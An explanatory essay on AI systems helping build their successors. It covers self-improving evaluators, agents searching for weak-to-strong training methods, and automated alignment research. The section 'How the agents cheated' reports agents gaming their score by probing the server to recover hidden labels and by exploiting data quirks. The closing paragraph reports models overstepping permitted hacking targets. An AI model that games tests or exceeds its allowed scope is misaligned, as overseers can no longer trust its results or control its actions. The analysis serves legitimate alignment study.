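Progress may have levelled off because the test stayed the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator improve along with the agents. In a post about the system, Iacob and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. Some tasks also have no test. For example, no program can establish whether a scientific paper is good, though records show which papers conferences have accepted.

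The system divides its search into periods. During each period, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents. Meanwhile, the search produces candidate evaluators and tests them on trusted examples, such as papers with known decisions. At the end of the period, the best candidate replaces the current evaluator if it does better on these examples. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores so that it does not rank agents by two different standards.

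A rival with only a few lucky answers should not win, so the system uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. After S correct and F incorrect answers, the estimate is a low percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

An evaluator that gets nine of ten examples right has an estimated accuracy of about 64 per cent at the fifth percentile. One that gets 85 of 100 right has an estimate of about 78 per cent, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

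Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a replacement can lose. If each estimate is within η of an evaluator's true accuracy Q on the trusted examples, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, the new evaluator is at most four points worse than the old one. But if the system makes fresh estimates each time, small losses could add up over many replacements. The four-point limit also applies only to accuracy on the trusted examples.

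The method helped even on tasks that already had tests, such as the difficult software tasks in DeepSWE. When the search used an improving code reviewer as well as the tests, it produced an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that passed 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks. A search with a fixed evaluator produced an agent that passed 75.0 per cent.

The researchers had four AI reviewers judge the scientific papers. The reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by the best new writer, compared with 21.8 per cent of those by a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without it the new writer's acceptance rate is still about 1.7 times the other writer's. However, one reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86 per cent, so it is hard to say what the average measures. No human reviewed the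 papers. The writers clearly became better at satisfying AI reviewers, but we don't know whether they produced better science.

The best new prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 on mathematical proofs, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but it earned full marks less often.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias towards AI-written papers. The search with a fixed evaluator had produced a reviewer that accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. They collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80 per cent of the known decisions. Similar rates indicate fairness only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody had checked.

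Iacob and colleagues say in their post that the trusted examples must remain part of the standard, because the system could otherwise drift away from any useful goal. They acknowledge that this limits the evaluator to what the examples can already measure. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, stresses that the work is preliminary and that longer searches are needed.

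### Where trust rests in each system

| System | What it can change | What decides which versions do well | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its code | A proof of higher utility | The axioms and the utility function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a fixed model | A fixed test | The model and the test |
| Hyperagents | That code and the procedure for improving it | A fixed test | The model and the test |
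| Red Queen Gödel Machine | All of that and the evaluator | An evaluator chosen with trusted examples | The model, the examples and how well they represent other cases |

In the three working systems, the parent proposes a change and a process designed by people determines what happens to the result, so the parent doesn't have to judge whether its child is trustworthy. This avoids having to prove that a successor is safe, but it works only if people can supply a good test or reliable examples.

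None of these systems retrains its underlying language model, so a child has the same network as its parent, and a better editing tool is unlikely to give it very different goals. People can also read every change to the code, although Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems may eventually change faster than people can inspect them. A chain that trains a new model at each step has neither advantage, because training can alter a model's goals and nobody can read them directly from its weights.

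### Agents that work out how to train a stronger model

Wen, Qiu and colleagues come closer to such a step in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Working with the AI company Anthropic, they had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This setup imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. OpenAI had studied it earlier, using methods that people devised.

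As in OpenAI's tests, the measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the strong one recovers, called the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Let w be the weak model's accuracy, c the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s its accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. Then

PGR = (s − w)/(c − w).

If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than the weak model.

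The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes, where they proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

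Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their simple methods trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and achieved a PGR of 0.68. People helped by giving each agent a different general direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made slower progress.

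The comparison with the human researchers is somewhat unfair. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, and these two were tuning known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to suit the test data. Even so, the difference is large, and the research problem was real.

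Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to tasks that the agents had not used in their search. The best method worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed for code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but so far there is no evidence that the methods help at that scale.

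### How the agents cheated

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- They noticed patterns in the data, such as that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct.
- They trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next.
- They worked out correct labels from the server's replies. An agent could change one answer, submit again and see whether the score rose or fell.
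- In the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, instead of learning from the teacher's labels.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. A limit on submissions helped only when it was extremely strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new data.

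This is a serious problem for a chain of successors. The agents were supposed to find a good way to supervise a stronger model, but they sometimes avoided the problem instead. The researchers caught this because they had the correct labels and could recognise the shortcuts. If the agents had been aligning a successor on questions that nobody could answer, a similar shortcut might have looked like success.

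### Agents that repair alignment failures

Other agents try to reduce bad behaviour in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that automatically retrains a model to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen and colleagues, August 2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure.

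The study measures how much "safety headroom" a method closes. Anthropic defines this on its research blog as the share of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that the method removes. For example, a method that raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 94 out of 100 closes 85 per cent of the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

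The best methods also reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations, and they still worked on models more than four times as large as those the agents had worked with. The result on larger models is especially relevant to a chain, because an agent will have to develop methods on existing models and apply them to a stronger one. However, closing the whole gap would mean only that a model gets a perfect score on a test, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to common failures, which public benchmarks already measure.

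### How much AI contributes to its successors

These experiments involved small models or limited tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the most advanced models also help develop their successors, but gives no figure. The available figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May. In a September post, it used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

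The two figures for Claude measure different things. A model can write most of the code for an experiment that people designed, so its share of the code overstates its share of the design. The share of work it leads is more relevant to a chain of successors, but how relevant depends on what the company counts as leading. If the figures are roughly right, people are still responsible for most of the design of new models, though their share is falling quickly.

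### Alignment that nobody can score

The evidence for the inductive step is therefore uneven. Agents can now make other agents better at coding and find ways to train a stronger model from a weaker one's labels, but every measured gain depends on a test, a set of correct answers or a panel of evaluators. None of these experiments measures whether each successor remains aligned on tasks its makers cannot check, which a safe chain also requires.

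Calculating PGR requires correct answers, both to score the student and to find out how well it could have done. If people had such answers for the tasks they want a superhuman AI to do, they could train it on them directly and would not need weak supervision.

Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would also work on problems that nobody can score. A method that succeeded on many unrelated tasks and on models of many sizes would give this hope some support. The present results give it little support, since only one of the two methods worked on both new tasks. Even success on more checkable tasks would not fully answer the objection that an agent might recognise work nobody can evaluate and behave differently on it.

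The researchers think the main difficulty is shifting from inventing methods to designing good evaluations. They could understand the agents' current ideas, but they expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if people reward only results. They suggest training the agents to explain their work clearly, which could help people follow the reasoning, though an explanation can be both persuasive and wrong.

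Measuring alignment is difficult even for behaviour that people can recognise once it has happened. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment, and that it could not identify a single cause. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. These tests should make the same failure easier to catch in the next model, but the company says finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains hard.
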